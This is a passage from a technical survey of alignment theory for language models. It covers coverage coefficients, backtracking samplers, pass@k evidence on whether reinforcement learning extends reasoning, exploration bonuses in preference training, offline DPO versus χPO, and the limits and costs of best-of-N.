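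Such errors do much less harm if the approximate scores are the exact values for some other reward. The sampler then draws from the optimal policy for that reward, and the error doesn't grow with length. But training a verifier by ordinary regression doesn't guarantee that its scores have this property.

### Backtracking with VGB

The algorithm that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, VGB, can delete tokens as well as add them. It adapts a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum introduced in 1989 for approximate counting and sampling. The walk moves through the tree of all prefixes. From the current prefix, it chooses between these moves:

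- It adds a token with weight equal to the token's reference probability times the verifier's score for the longer prefix.
- It deletes the last token with weight equal to the score of the current prefix.

At each step, the walk also stays where it is with probability 1/2, which the analysis needs for technical reasons.

With the verifier that ignores the latest bit, the walk is still equally likely to add a 0 or a 1. But when it next moves, it goes forward with probability 0.59 if that bit was a 1 and 0.35 if it was a 0, so it deletes zeros more often than ones.

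The walk has the right long-run distribution over finished responses even if the intermediate scores are wrong. The connection between each prefix and its one-token extension has a weight equal to the reference probability of the extended prefix times its score, and VGB chooses each connection in proportion to its weight. In such a walk, the long-run probability of any point is proportional to the total weight of its connections. A finished response has only one connection. If the final score is exact, its weight is π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β), which is the optimal policy up to a constant factor. Errors in the intermediate scores affect only how long the walk takes to converge to this distribution.

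Theorem 4.1 of Rohatgi and colleagues bounds this time when every intermediate score is within a factor of 1 + ε_V of the truth and the final reward is exact. After about H² · (1 + ε_V)⁴ steps, the walk is at a finished response with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε_V)H). If it is, the response has almost exactly the optimal distribution. Repeating the walk until it ends at a finished response takes on the order of H³ steps in total, which is about 33,000 for 32 tokens and a billion for 1,000. A known modification reduces the order to H², and generating tokens in blocks makes H smaller.

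A trained verifier may be accurate on most prefixes and far off on a few. If the errors are small only on average, over prefixes from the optimal policy, a second theorem gives a weaker guarantee after about H⁵ steps. Except for a fraction δ of the optimal policy's responses, VGB produces each response with at least

δ/(48H(1 + ε_V)²)

times its optimal probability. With accurate scores, H = 32 and δ = 0.1, this factor is about 1 in 15,000. The second theorem therefore rules out a complete failure to produce good responses but doesn't promise a nearly optimal policy.

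Rohatgi and colleagues also show that several more familiar accuracy conditions, including a small mean squared error in Q, are too weak for any efficient algorithm to work. They leave open when standard training produces a verifier that is good enough. The theorems don't include the number of labels needed to train the verifier, so they give no bound on T_data.

### Experiments with backtracking

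Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB mainly against the sampler that only moves forward. On the task with a, b and c, they trained the verifier instead of adding errors by hand. VGB's output was closer to the target distribution, and its advantage grew with length.

They then trained a small transformer to write balanced sequences of round and square brackets, with 80% square brackets in the training data, and had it complete a prefix made only of round ones. They compared VGB with methods that draw several blocks of tokens and select among them, using up to 32 candidates so that the number of model queries was similar. No setting they tried for these methods beat VGB on both accuracy and the number of different correct answers.

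On a more realistic task, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function. The error in the distribution of test-case lengths was 69.8 for VGB and 92.2 for the forward-only sampler (standard errors 8.0 and 6.6 over 20 runs), a difference of a little over two standard errors. The two methods did about equally well on the types of object in the tests and on the share of distinct tests.

Backtracking also helped in a task without a trained verifier, where the same model had to write 32-token sentences without the letter "e". The score was zero for any prefix that contained an "e", and otherwise depended only on the number of tokens left. GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences as more coherent than those of the forward-only sampler, which can avoid the letter at each step but can't undo an awkward beginning.

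In these experiments, VGB stopped as soon as it reached a finished response. This saves time, but Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that it can bias the output, so the first theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to these runs. Even with this shortcut, VGB usually needed more computation than the forward-only sampler.

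## Experiments: coverage in trained models and the value of active exploration

How much poor coverage matters depends on how rarely a real reference policy produces good responses. Researchers measure this by drawing many responses to the same problem and counting the correct ones. With enough attempts, language models often solve problems that they usually get wrong, but researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning lets them solve any others. In tests of active exploration, adding an exploration bonus to DPO gave small gains, and choosing diverse responses to label gave larger ones.

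### Repeated sampling

Let p be the probability that a model's response to a given problem is correct. The chance that at least one of k independent responses is correct is then 1 − (1 − p)^k. Researchers call the average of this number over a benchmark pass@k. To estimate it for one problem, they draw N responses, count the c correct ones, and compute

1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the chance that a random k of the N responses include a correct one. With one correct response among 100, for example, the estimate of pass@10 is 0.1.

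If rewards are 0 or 1, p also determines how far the optimal policy departs from the reference policy on that problem. As in the analysis of A*-PO, the largest probability ratio is 1/(p + (1 − p) · exp(−1/β)). At β = 0.1, this gives:

| Base success rate p | Average draws until a success | Draws for a 95% chance of success | Largest ratio | Optimal policy's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 29 | 10 | 99.96% |
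| 0.001 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 957 | 96% |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 18,000 | 18% |
| 0.0000001 | 10 million | 30 million | 22,000 | 0.2% |

C_cov is the maximum of the fourth column over all prompts. It is close to 1/p for the hardest solvable prompt until it approaches its ceiling of exp(1/β). When 1/p is well above that ceiling, even the optimal policy rarely solves the problem, because the KL penalty for solving it reliably would exceed the reward.

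*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) showed how much a model can gain from repeated sampling alone, with up to 10,000 responses per problem. A problem counted as solved if at least one response was correct. On 128 competition-style mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 82.9% with 100 responses and 98.44% with 10,000. Gemma-2B, a much weaker model, went from 0.02% with one response to 7.1% with 10,000 on programming contest problems. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time.

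Repetition could even save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39. But the correct attempt still has to be identified, which software tests do automatically. For the MATH problems, Brown and colleagues tried majority voting and learned reward models, and with either method accuracy rose by no more than a percentage point between 100 and 10,000 samples.

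These curves barely constrain C_cov, which depends on the worst case. At k = 10,000, Llama-3-8B-Instruct failed to solve two MATH problems. For each, 10,000 failures suggest only that p is below about 3 in 10,000. If p is exactly zero for both, they do not increase C_cov, because the optimal policy then equals the reference policy on those prompts. If p is one in a million for either, C_cov is about a million at small β. Pass@k also depends on the benchmark and sampling temperature, and applies only to pass-or-fail rewards.

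Poor coverage does occur in practice. Brown and colleagues tested eight Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters on the programming contests, and none solved a single problem in 10,000 attempts. They suspect that the models had seen too little code in training.

### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards usually raises pass@1. If it also taught a model to solve new problems, the trained model should still have a higher pass@k than the base model when k is large.

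Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the opposite. In mathematics, they compared base models (Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B) with versions of the same models trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models scored higher on every benchmark once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at k = 128. They found the same pattern in programming and visual reasoning.

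Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores in mathematics, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. These were the problems that the model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model solved 25 of them and gave sound reasoning at least once for 24. The trained model also solved 25 and gave sound reasoning at least once for 23.

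During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Six algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model learns from the responses of a stronger one, raised pass@k at every k.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that, at the sample sizes tested, more questions lost a verified solution through reinforcement learning than gained one.

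GRPO's learning method partly explains this. It draws a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every response in the group is wrong, the model learns nothing about correctness from that prompt. When each response has probability p = 0.01 of being correct, this happens with 92% of groups of 8, 73% of groups of 32 and 0.6% of groups of 512. *BroRL* (2025) therefore proposes drawing more responses per prompt, and proves that this reduces a harmful term in the update that comes from responses outside the sample. Yue and colleagues found that going from 8 to 32 responses helped slightly, but the base model still outperformed the trained model at large k. Drawing larger groups is still passive exploration, and each response requires a reward query.

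### When the curves really cross

In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) tests whether the apparent crossings are statistically sound. Estimates of pass@k for neighbouring values of k reuse the same responses, so separate error bars can't establish that two curves cross. Yang computes a confidence band for the whole difference curve. A crossover counts only if the trained model is significantly ahead at some k and significantly behind at a larger one.

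By this standard, much of the earlier evidence is weak. Nine public models, sampled with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens, produced only one narrow crossover, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Yue and colleagues had also analysed four of these models, and three of the four failed the test. Their curves may still cross, because differences at large k depend on a few problems, and even a thousand problems can be too few to detect them.

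The token limit also matters because a response that runs out of space before its final answer counts as wrong. At a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of space in 30.6% of its responses, while DeepScaleR-1.5B, a model trained from it, did so in 12.2%. Their curves crossed at a limit of 32,000 tokens but not at 8,000.

For a cleaner test, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems, removed overlaps with DeepScaleR's training data, and drew 128 responses per problem with a limit of 32,768 tokens. The differences from the base model, in percentage points, were:

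| Trained model | Difference at k = 1 | Difference at k = 128 | Significant crossover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | no |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | no |

ProRL-1.5B was trained for unusually long, and *BroRL* cites this work as evidence that prolonged training can expand what a model can solve. On these competition problems, however, ProRL-1.5B fell behind its base model at k = 63 or earlier.

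Yang also trained several models from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and tested them on 3,000 new problems with k up to 4,096. All four GRPO runs, including one with a weak KL penalty, fell behind the base model near k = 200 and stayed behind. Supervised fine-tuning kept its lead over the base model at every k. So the effect that Yue and colleagues described occurs in some models but not all, and it is often small.

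### Why the objective doesn't explain the loss

The KL-regularised objective itself doesn't favour such a loss. Let q be the optimal policy's success rate on a problem. With rewards of 0 or 1, the closed form gives

log(q/(1 − q)) = log(p/(1 − p)) + 1/β.

Every problem with p strictly between 0 and 1 gets a higher success rate, so the optimal policy is ahead of the reference policy at every k. A model whose pass@k falls below that of its base is therefore not the optimal policy on the problems tested. (The same is true without a penalty, since the optimal policy then solves every solvable problem.)

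One result of Yue and colleagues therefore looks like an effect of the training procedure. When they added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 hardly changed but pass@128 fell sharply. If that coefficient is β, the optimal policy may raise the log-odds of success by 1,000, so the penalty should hardly restrict it.

The formula also implies that problems with equal p end up with equal q. Yang found large departures from this. The base model of ProRL-1.5B solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none.

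Training did raise the success rate on most hard problems. Among those that the base model had solved only once in 128 to 256 attempts, the ones that the trained model could still solve typically became two to seven times as likely to be solved. The loss at large k came from the trained model's success rate falling to zero on 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve. On each of these problems, the trained model usually repeated the same wrong answer, which was often already the base model's most common mistake. It still failed on most of them even when Yang gave it up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue from.

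Yang's explanation is that training may sharpen the base model's whole distribution as well as rewarding correct answers. If the base model's errors are concentrated on one mistake, sharpening can make that mistake dominate. If its errors are scattered, any single mistake is less likely to overtake the correct answer.

### Claims of new solutions

Several papers report that reinforcement learning found solutions outside the base model's reach. Perhaps the clearest contrast is in *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), where a vision-language model had to find its way through mazes. On mazes with at least five steps or two turns, the base model's pass@k stayed at 0% up to k = 512. After training, the model solved about 10% of the two-turn mazes. The paper concludes that the base model had no valid solutions "regardless of sampling budget", but no finite number of failures can show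 this. If a model fails 512 times on one maze, its success rate there could still be as high as about 1 in 170, although failures on many mazes make a rate that high less likely.

The evidence in *KARL* (2026), which trains knowledge agents from GLM 4.5 Air, is weaker. The trained agent's best of two attempts scored higher than the base model's best of sixteen. *KARL* cites this result, along with solutions to previously unsolved prompts, as a sign of new capabilities. But training can produce the same best-of-two result by improving success rates on problems the base model can already solve. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 5% to 40%, at least one of two attempts succeeds 64% of the time, compared with 56% for sixteen attempts before training.

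In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained with a new method solved three AIME 2025 problems that neither the base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, nor a GRPO-trained version solved. The 15 correct solutions had high perplexity under the base model, meaning it assigned low probability to their tokens on average. Yue and colleagues had found that their trained model's responses had low perplexity under its base, and argued from this that the base model could already produce them.

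Perplexity can't settle the question. A response of 1,000 tokens with a perplexity of 1.5 has a probability of about 10^−176, but the model may still solve the problem often, because p is the sum of the probabilities of all correct responses. The samples were also small, since Yue and colleagues analysed only 16 responses from each model to each of two problems.

*MATH-Beyond* (2025) measures expansion more directly. It takes problems that a base model hasn't solved and counts how many a trained model solves within 1,024 attempts. Current reinforcement learning achieved only modest expansion. The paper contrasts this with distillation and suggests that exploration is the bottleneck, since base models can learn the missing solutions from a teacher. Such a test needs a fresh round of base-model samples as a control, because a model that solves a problem with probability 0.001 per attempt has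 a 36% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row. It would then have a 64% chance of solving the problem within another 1,024 attempts, without any training.

Other papers question what pass@k measures. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) compares Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B on five mathematical benchmarks and counts a response only if a second model also accepts its reasoning. The paper also confirms, from a reading of individual responses, that the base model often reaches correct answers through flawed reasoning. This is compatible with the hand checks of Yue and colleagues, who looked for one sound solution per problem, because a model that often guesses can still sometimes reason correctly.

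*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding before training but solved afterward. With random sampling, the base model already solved them 23.5% of the time on average, and it solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Much of the gain in this study came from better formatting, although longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

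*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) changed a small fraction of Qwen3-4B-Base's token choices on 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on these problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The base model had a higher pass@256 than the RL-trained model when its token choices were changed in this way.

Small changes in the probabilities of individual tokens can greatly change the probability of a whole response. If training makes each of ten token choices five times as likely, the whole response becomes about ten million times as likely. A search for new solutions may therefore produce responses that are new as a whole, even though every step in them was already plausible.

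The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that the outcome depends on how close the base model is to the limit of what it can do. Most of these results fit that conclusion. On problems the base model solves fairly often, training mainly makes success more reliable. The best evidence that training produces new solutions comes from tasks just beyond the base model's range, such as slightly longer mazes.

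A genuinely new solution wouldn't contradict the coverage lower bound (Theorem 2.1), because the hard problem in its proof has a single prompt and no easier problems to learn from. A model trained on thousands of problems may learn a technique from easy ones and apply it to a problem it never solved by chance.

### Exploration bonuses in preference training

XPO, SELM and VPO (from *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, 2024) add nearly the same exploration bonus to the DPO loss. Xie and colleagues describe XPO as a one-line change to existing code.

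The XPO experiments used a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model, with a separate preference model in place of human raters. The baseline was three rounds of DPO with the same amount of data. *Self-Exploring Language Models* (2024) compared SELM with DPO from two starting models, using 61,000 preference pairs and a machine with eight A100 GPUs. It reports that the exploration bonus added almost no computation.

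The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an automatic judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The win rates are corrected for answer length.

| Method and starting model | Before training | DPO, round 3 | With bonus, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO, Llama-3-8B-Flow-SFT | 9.1% | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| SELM, Zephyr-7B-SFT | 8.0% | 22.2% | 24.3% |
| SELM, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | 33.2% | 34.7% |

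The bonus adds about two points each time. Xie and colleagues warn that runs with different random seeds can differ by 3 to 4 points on such benchmarks, so any one of these gains could be chance. All three gains go in the same direction, which is some evidence against that. However, SELM was slightly behind DPO after the second round with both starting models. On GSM8K, DPO's score fell from 77.8% after the first round to 72.9% after the third, while XPO's fell only from 76.6% to 76.0%.

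The claimed savings in data are also uncertain. Xie and colleagues compared XPO with a model whose developers had generated four times as many responses. XPO scored higher on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark (27.2 against 23.1), but lower on AlpacaEval (29.4% against 31.7%). Plain DPO, which has no bonus, also beat that model on Arena-Hard, scoring 24.9 with the smaller dataset.

Starting from the Zephyr model, SELM beat DPO in direct comparisons, even when DPO had twice the data. But DPO had barely improved between its second and third rounds, so more data may not have helped it much.

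*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) compares several bonuses within the same DPO procedure, on two H200 GPUs. In a small bandit problem, DPO settles on a locally good response, while adding the paper's new bonus leads to the best one. The main language-model experiments use the best result from bonus strengths ranging from 1 down to 10^−8, which can exaggerate the gain. If five settings had the same true performance and independent random errors, the best of them would on average score 1.16 standard deviations above the true value.

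These tests cover little of the regime in which theory predicts a large benefit from active exploration. The XPO experiment started from a model that already won 9% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, so good responses were not extremely rare. It ran for only three rounds, so the exploration bonus could influence only the second and third batches of samples. Theorem 2.1 and the exponential lower bound for online DPO concern problems with far worse coverage.

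Nor does a gain from XPO on ordinary prompts refute Theorem 4.1, which rules out only a guarantee that covers every linear softmax problem.

### Choosing diverse responses

RepExp, the novelty filter of Tuyls and colleagues, produced larger savings, measured mainly by how many responses the verifier must check before it finds a correct one. RepExp sends the verifier the most novel responses from a pool, while the baseline sends a random selection from the same pool.

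For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, RepExp improved on random selection by more than 50% on two mathematical benchmarks, a programming benchmark and Game-of-24, an arithmetic puzzle. It helped most on hard questions. On the hardest Game-of-24 puzzles, Phi-4 needed a third as many checks with RepExp as with random selection. Weak models such as Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct gained nothing or did worse, probably because their hidden states are less informative. RepExp also didn't help when the pool of responses was drawn at high temperature. Tuyls and colleagues suspect this is because incoherent responses look novel without being correct.

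RepExp reduced the number of checks most in protein design, where real verification would take laboratory work. For each prompt, a generative model produced 2,048 protein sequences, and a structure-prediction program replaced laboratory tests. Random selection needed 240.3 checks on average to find a plausible protein, and RepExp needed 6.7.

A learner that checks seven proteins still has to generate all 2,048, so the method is worthwhile only when checking a protein takes far more resources than generating one. Tuyls and colleagues also tried applying the bonus to each token during generation, which removes the need for a pool. On 200 hard MATH questions, this solved fewer problems than ordinary sampling when the budget was small, but more once the budget exceeded roughly 500 to 650 responses. It also required at least one extra pass through the network per token.

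In their training experiments, Tuyls and colleagues added the novelty score to the reward in GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way and compared the result with the untrained model, ordinary GRPO, and a method that gives extra reward to unlikely correct responses. Ordinary GRPO again fell below the untrained model at large k, and the novelty bonus largely prevented this. On AIME 2024, the model trained with the bonus needed 80 attempts to match GRPO's pass@256, or 3.2 times fewer. Across the three mathematical benchmarks, this factor ranged from 3.2 to 13.4.

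This saving applies to attempts after training. It doesn't show that training needed fewer reward labels, because both methods send every sampled response to the verifier. The model trained with the bonus also produced responses that were less likely under the base model than those from ordinary GRPO, which suggests that it had moved further from familiar solutions.

### A missing comparison

None of these experiments tests the predicted separation between proper and improper exploration. The comparison of RepExp with random selection comes closest, because random selection amounts to proper exploration with the base model, while RepExp's filtering by novelty is improper. In the protein experiment, RepExp needed about one thirty-sixth as many checks as random selection.

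But the proper method in that comparison is passive, and neither method learns from the results of its checks. Theorem 4.1 also covers learners that, like XPO, use earlier rewards to choose a better policy for exploration. The methods in the training experiments of Tuyls and colleagues do learn, but all of them submit every response they sample.

A direct test would give XPO and a filtering learner such as SpannerSampling the same starting model and the same number of reward labels. The experimenter would then make good responses gradually rarer and record how many samples and how much computing time each method needs to come within a fixed distance of the optimum. A linear softmax policy on top of a frozen network would keep the test close to the theory, because one can compute the novelty scores exactly. If the separation occurs here, the filtering learner should need more samples as coverage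 worsens but no more labels, while XPO should need more labels or take much longer to minimise its loss. The test could show whether the hardness appears on features from a trained network. Theorem 4.1 leaves this open because it relies on specially built formulas.

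## What the results imply for alignment methods in use

With poor coverage, every alignment method in common use needs more reward labels or more samples. PPO, GRPO and DPO need more reward labels, and best-of-N needs more samples for each answer. Methods that filter responses before labelling them need more samples during training.

### PPO and GRPO

PPO and GRPO sample responses from the current model, score all of them, and make the high-scoring ones more likely. Foster and colleagues classify both methods, like online DPO, as passive exploration. The lower bound of C_cov labels is proved only for online DPO, but the same reasoning applies to PPO and GRPO, because neither can reinforce a good response until the model samples one by chance. With linear softmax policies, Theorem 4.1 would also apply to both, because they submit every response they sample for scoring.

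None of this matters much when β is at least R_max, because C_cov is then at most e (about 2.7) and passive exploration needs few labels.

If a program checks the answers, each sampled response uses one reward query. In classical RLHF, PPO uses a reward model fitted to human comparisons, often of responses from the reference policy. PPO can query this model millions of times without another human label, but these queries give no reliable information about responses that the human labels didn't cover. The theory of offline learning therefore applies, as it does to ordinary DPO.

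### Offline DPO and χPO

An offline method learns from a fixed set of labelled responses. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure how well responses from the reference policy cover a policy π by the average ratio

C^π = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

C_cov is the maximum of this ratio for the optimal policy. At β = 0.1 in the first example with A, B and C, the average is 88 and the maximum is 94.

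The number of labels that DPO needs grows with the largest C^π of any policy in the class, even if a policy with much better coverage would be good enough. A response that rarely appears in the data may get too high an estimated reward by chance. Overestimating the reward by 1 multiplies the response's weight by exp(1/β), or about 485 million at β = 0.05, so the KL penalty does little to keep the policy away from that response.

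Huang and colleagues' alternative, χPO, changes one line of DPO. Where DPO's loss contains log z, with z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), χPO has z + log z. This adds a penalty on the average ratio itself, and it limits the optimal policy's probability ratios to the order of 1 + R_max/β, which is 21 at β = 0.05 and R_max = 1. With n comparisons and a suitable β, χPO's expected reward is lower than that of a policy π by at most the order of

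exp(2R_max) · √(C^π · log|Π|/n),

where |Π| is the size of the policy class and the formula omits a factor for the range of the implied rewards.

In the example where C has reference probability 0.0001, always answering B has a C^π of 10 and always answering C has a C^π of 10,000. By this bound, χPO needs a thousand times as many labels to compete with the second policy as with the first. Offline learners can't avoid this dependence on coverage in general. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) considers S prompts with A unrelated responses each. When β is small, no offline learner with fewer than about 10 · S · A · C* · log A labels can guarantee a shortfall below the order of 1/log A, where C* is a coverage coefficient.

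Huang and colleagues also give an example in which, with n labels, DPO's shortfall shrinks only as 1/log n for every choice of β, while χPO's shrinks as 1/√n. Halving the shortfall therefore requires squaring the number of labels for DPO but only quadrupling it for χPO. In their summarisation experiment, the two methods had similar win rates at β = 0.05 after one pass through the data (56.5% for χPO and 55.8% for DPO). At β = 0.005 after four passes, χPO's win rate was 51.6% and DPO's was 0.5%.

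Another proposed remedy adds a term to DPO that rewards high probability on the reference policy's responses, but it fails in the same example. Huang and colleagues find this surprising because XPO's exploration bonus is the same term with the opposite sign, and XPO has a guarantee under similar conditions.

These guarantees assume realisability. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where that assumption fails and compares DPO with two-stage RLHF, which fits a reward model first. With unlimited data, two-stage RLHF is at least as good as DPO if the reward class contains the true reward but the policy class lacks the optimal policy. DPO is at least as good in the reverse case.

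Shi and colleagues also constructed a problem in which only k of d features matter. With n comparisons, DPO's error is at least of order d/n, while a reward model that exploits the sparsity has an error of at most order √(k log d/n). Ignoring constants, these bounds prove an advantage for the reward model only on small datasets, where n is below d²/(k log d), or about 24,000 comparisons for d = 896 and k = 5.

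### Best-of-N and the KL-regularised optimum

Best-of-N draws N responses from the reference policy, scores them with a reward model or checker, and returns the best. It needs no training beyond the reward model. Theorems 2.1 and 4.1 concern learning an unknown reward, so they don't limit best-of-N once a reward model exists. But coverage determines how large N must be, because rarer responses take more draws to find, and the model has to make these draws again for every answer.

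In the first example with A, B and C, at β = 0.1, the best choice of N is about 285. Best-of-285 returns C 94% of the time and B otherwise, and its value of J_β is only 0.0004 below the optimum. Rejection sampling produces exact samples from the optimal policy with an average of 94 draws, but it requires the size of each reward and an upper bound on the rewards, while best-of-N requires only a ranking.

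Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) show in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that, for a single choice with continuous rewards, best-of-N has the same distribution as the optimal policy if and only if the gap between a response's reward and the maximum is exponentially distributed with mean β(N − 1).

Suppose that each token in a sequence of m tokens depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, and that the reward is a sum of local terms. With a KL budget of δ per token and N = exp(mδ), the KL divergence of best-of-N from the optimal policy, divided by m, tends to zero as m grows. This extends an earlier result for independent tokens, but N grows exponentially with length. At δ = 0.05, N is about 22,000 for 200 tokens and 5 × 10^21 for 1,000. The total divergence may also keep growing, as long as it grows more slowly than m. The shortfall in J_β is β times this total,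 so it may grow too.

How much reward can any method gain for a given KL divergence? Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact answer, which follows from the closed form. Since r(y) = β log(π*_β(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z, averaging r over the optimal policy and subtracting its average over the reference policy gives

reward gain = β · [KL(π*_β‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π*_β)].

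The sum in brackets is called the Jeffreys divergence. In the example at β = 0.1, the two terms are 4.22 and 4.91, so the gain is 0.913.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues go too far in saying that this disproves an older rule, by which the gain grows as the square root of the KL divergence. The rule holds if the rewards of the reference policy's responses have a normal distribution with standard deviation s, because the exact gain is then s · √(2KL). It can fail for other distributions.

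The gain is also equal to the covariance, under the reference policy, between r and exp(r/β)/Z. A developer can therefore estimate it without training anything. The developer draws n responses to a prompt from the reference policy, scores them, and gives response i the weight

w_i = exp(r_i/β) / Σ_j exp(r_j/β).

The estimated gain is Σ w_i r_i minus the plain average of the rewards. The estimated KL divergence is Σ w_i r_i/β minus the logarithm of the average of exp(r_i/β). Repeating the calculation for many values of β gives an estimate of the highest achievable reward at each KL divergence.

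In experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, the estimated gain typically settled with fewer than a thousand responses per prompt, although it took more when β was small. But an estimate can settle on the wrong value. In the example where C has probability 0.0001 and β = 0.05, a sample of 1,000 responses misses C 90% of the time, and the estimated gain is then about 0.45 instead of the true 0.93.

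Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the estimated limit with real methods on summarisation, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, and on safety, using the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr. Best-of-N came close to the limit at every KL divergence. PPO and GRPO stayed well below it, even after an extensive search of training settings. Poor coverage is an unlikely explanation, because best-of-N drew its responses from the same base model and needed only about 20 per prompt at a KL divergence of 2. The gap more likely comes from how PPO and GRPO optimise, though two tasks with small models are limited evidence.

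The comparison also ignores how much computation each answer takes. A model trained to the optimal policy can answer with one draw instead of many. Best-of-K has a KL divergence of at most log K from the reference policy, and no policy has a higher J_β than the optimal one. The optimal policy's expected reward is therefore at most β log K below that of best-of-K. For K = 16 and β = 0.05, the difference is at most 0.14. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* proves a related bound for imperfectly trained policies, with an additional term proportional to the training loss.

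With a learned reward, a larger N can also select for the reward model's errors. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) proposes choosing N by an estimate of the true value. A cautious version uses N = 1 unless there is statistical evidence of an improvement. More labels make the reward model more accurate, but with diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gain in true reward from best-of-N scales as √(log M), where M is the number of labelled comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises √(log M) by only 41%.

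### Pipelines that filter before labelling

Some pipelines sample many responses, filter them, label a few and retrain. If the filter processes the responses before anyone requests a reward, the exploration is improper in the sense of Theorem 4.1, as is the exploration in the first phase of SpannerSampling.

A pipeline that scores every response and then retrains on the correct ones is proper, because it filters only after labelling. Labelling a random subset is also proper, since each labelled response has the same distribution as an unfiltered one. Deleting duplicates before labelling makes exploration improper, and on the hard problems behind Theorem 4.1 it would avoid most of the wasted labels.

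The theorem does not apply to improper exploration, but such exploration can still fail if a pipeline sends human raters only the responses that its current reward model scores highly. In the example with A, B and C, a reward model fitted to labels for A and B may give C the same score as A. The filter then passes B and discards C, even when C is in the sample. Retraining on the filtered labels doesn't correct C's score, because none of them are for C. A filter based on novelty would pass C.

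### When extra sampling is cheaper than extra labels

Suppose a learner has to find a response that has probability 1/C_cov of being drawn. About 3C_cov draws are enough to find it 95% of the time. A passive learner labels every draw. A filtering learner labels only 100 responses but, because its filter is imperfect, has to draw ten times as many as the passive learner. For illustration, suppose a sample costs $0.001 and a label costs $1.

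| C_cov | Draws by the passive learner | Cost of labelling every draw | Cost with the filter | Label price at which the costs are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | $300 | $103 | $0.0135 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | $3,003 | $130 | $0.0093 |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | $30,030 | $400 | $0.0090 |

In general, let the passive learner make N draws, and let the filtering learner make κN draws and request T labels. Filtering is cheaper when

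price per label / price per sample > (κ − 1)/(1 − T/N).

Once N is much larger than T, the right side is about κ − 1, regardless of coverage. With κ = 10, extra sampling saves money if a label costs more than about nine samples. When C_cov is 10, the passive learner needs only 30 labels, so a filter that requests 100 saves no labels. The price per sample should also include the cost of running the filter. This cost can matter when an automatic checker is nearly free.

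The guarantee for SpannerSampling involves a much larger κ. With ten features and β = ε = 0.1, even the version with the smaller T_span uses 10^8 · C_cov draws and 10,000 labels. If C_cov is at its ceiling of 22,000, the draws would cost $2.2 billion. A passive learner that succeeded with 22,000 labels would be cheaper unless each label cost more than about $180,000. The economic case for filtering therefore depends on experiments such as those with RepExp, where filtered and random selection used the same pool.

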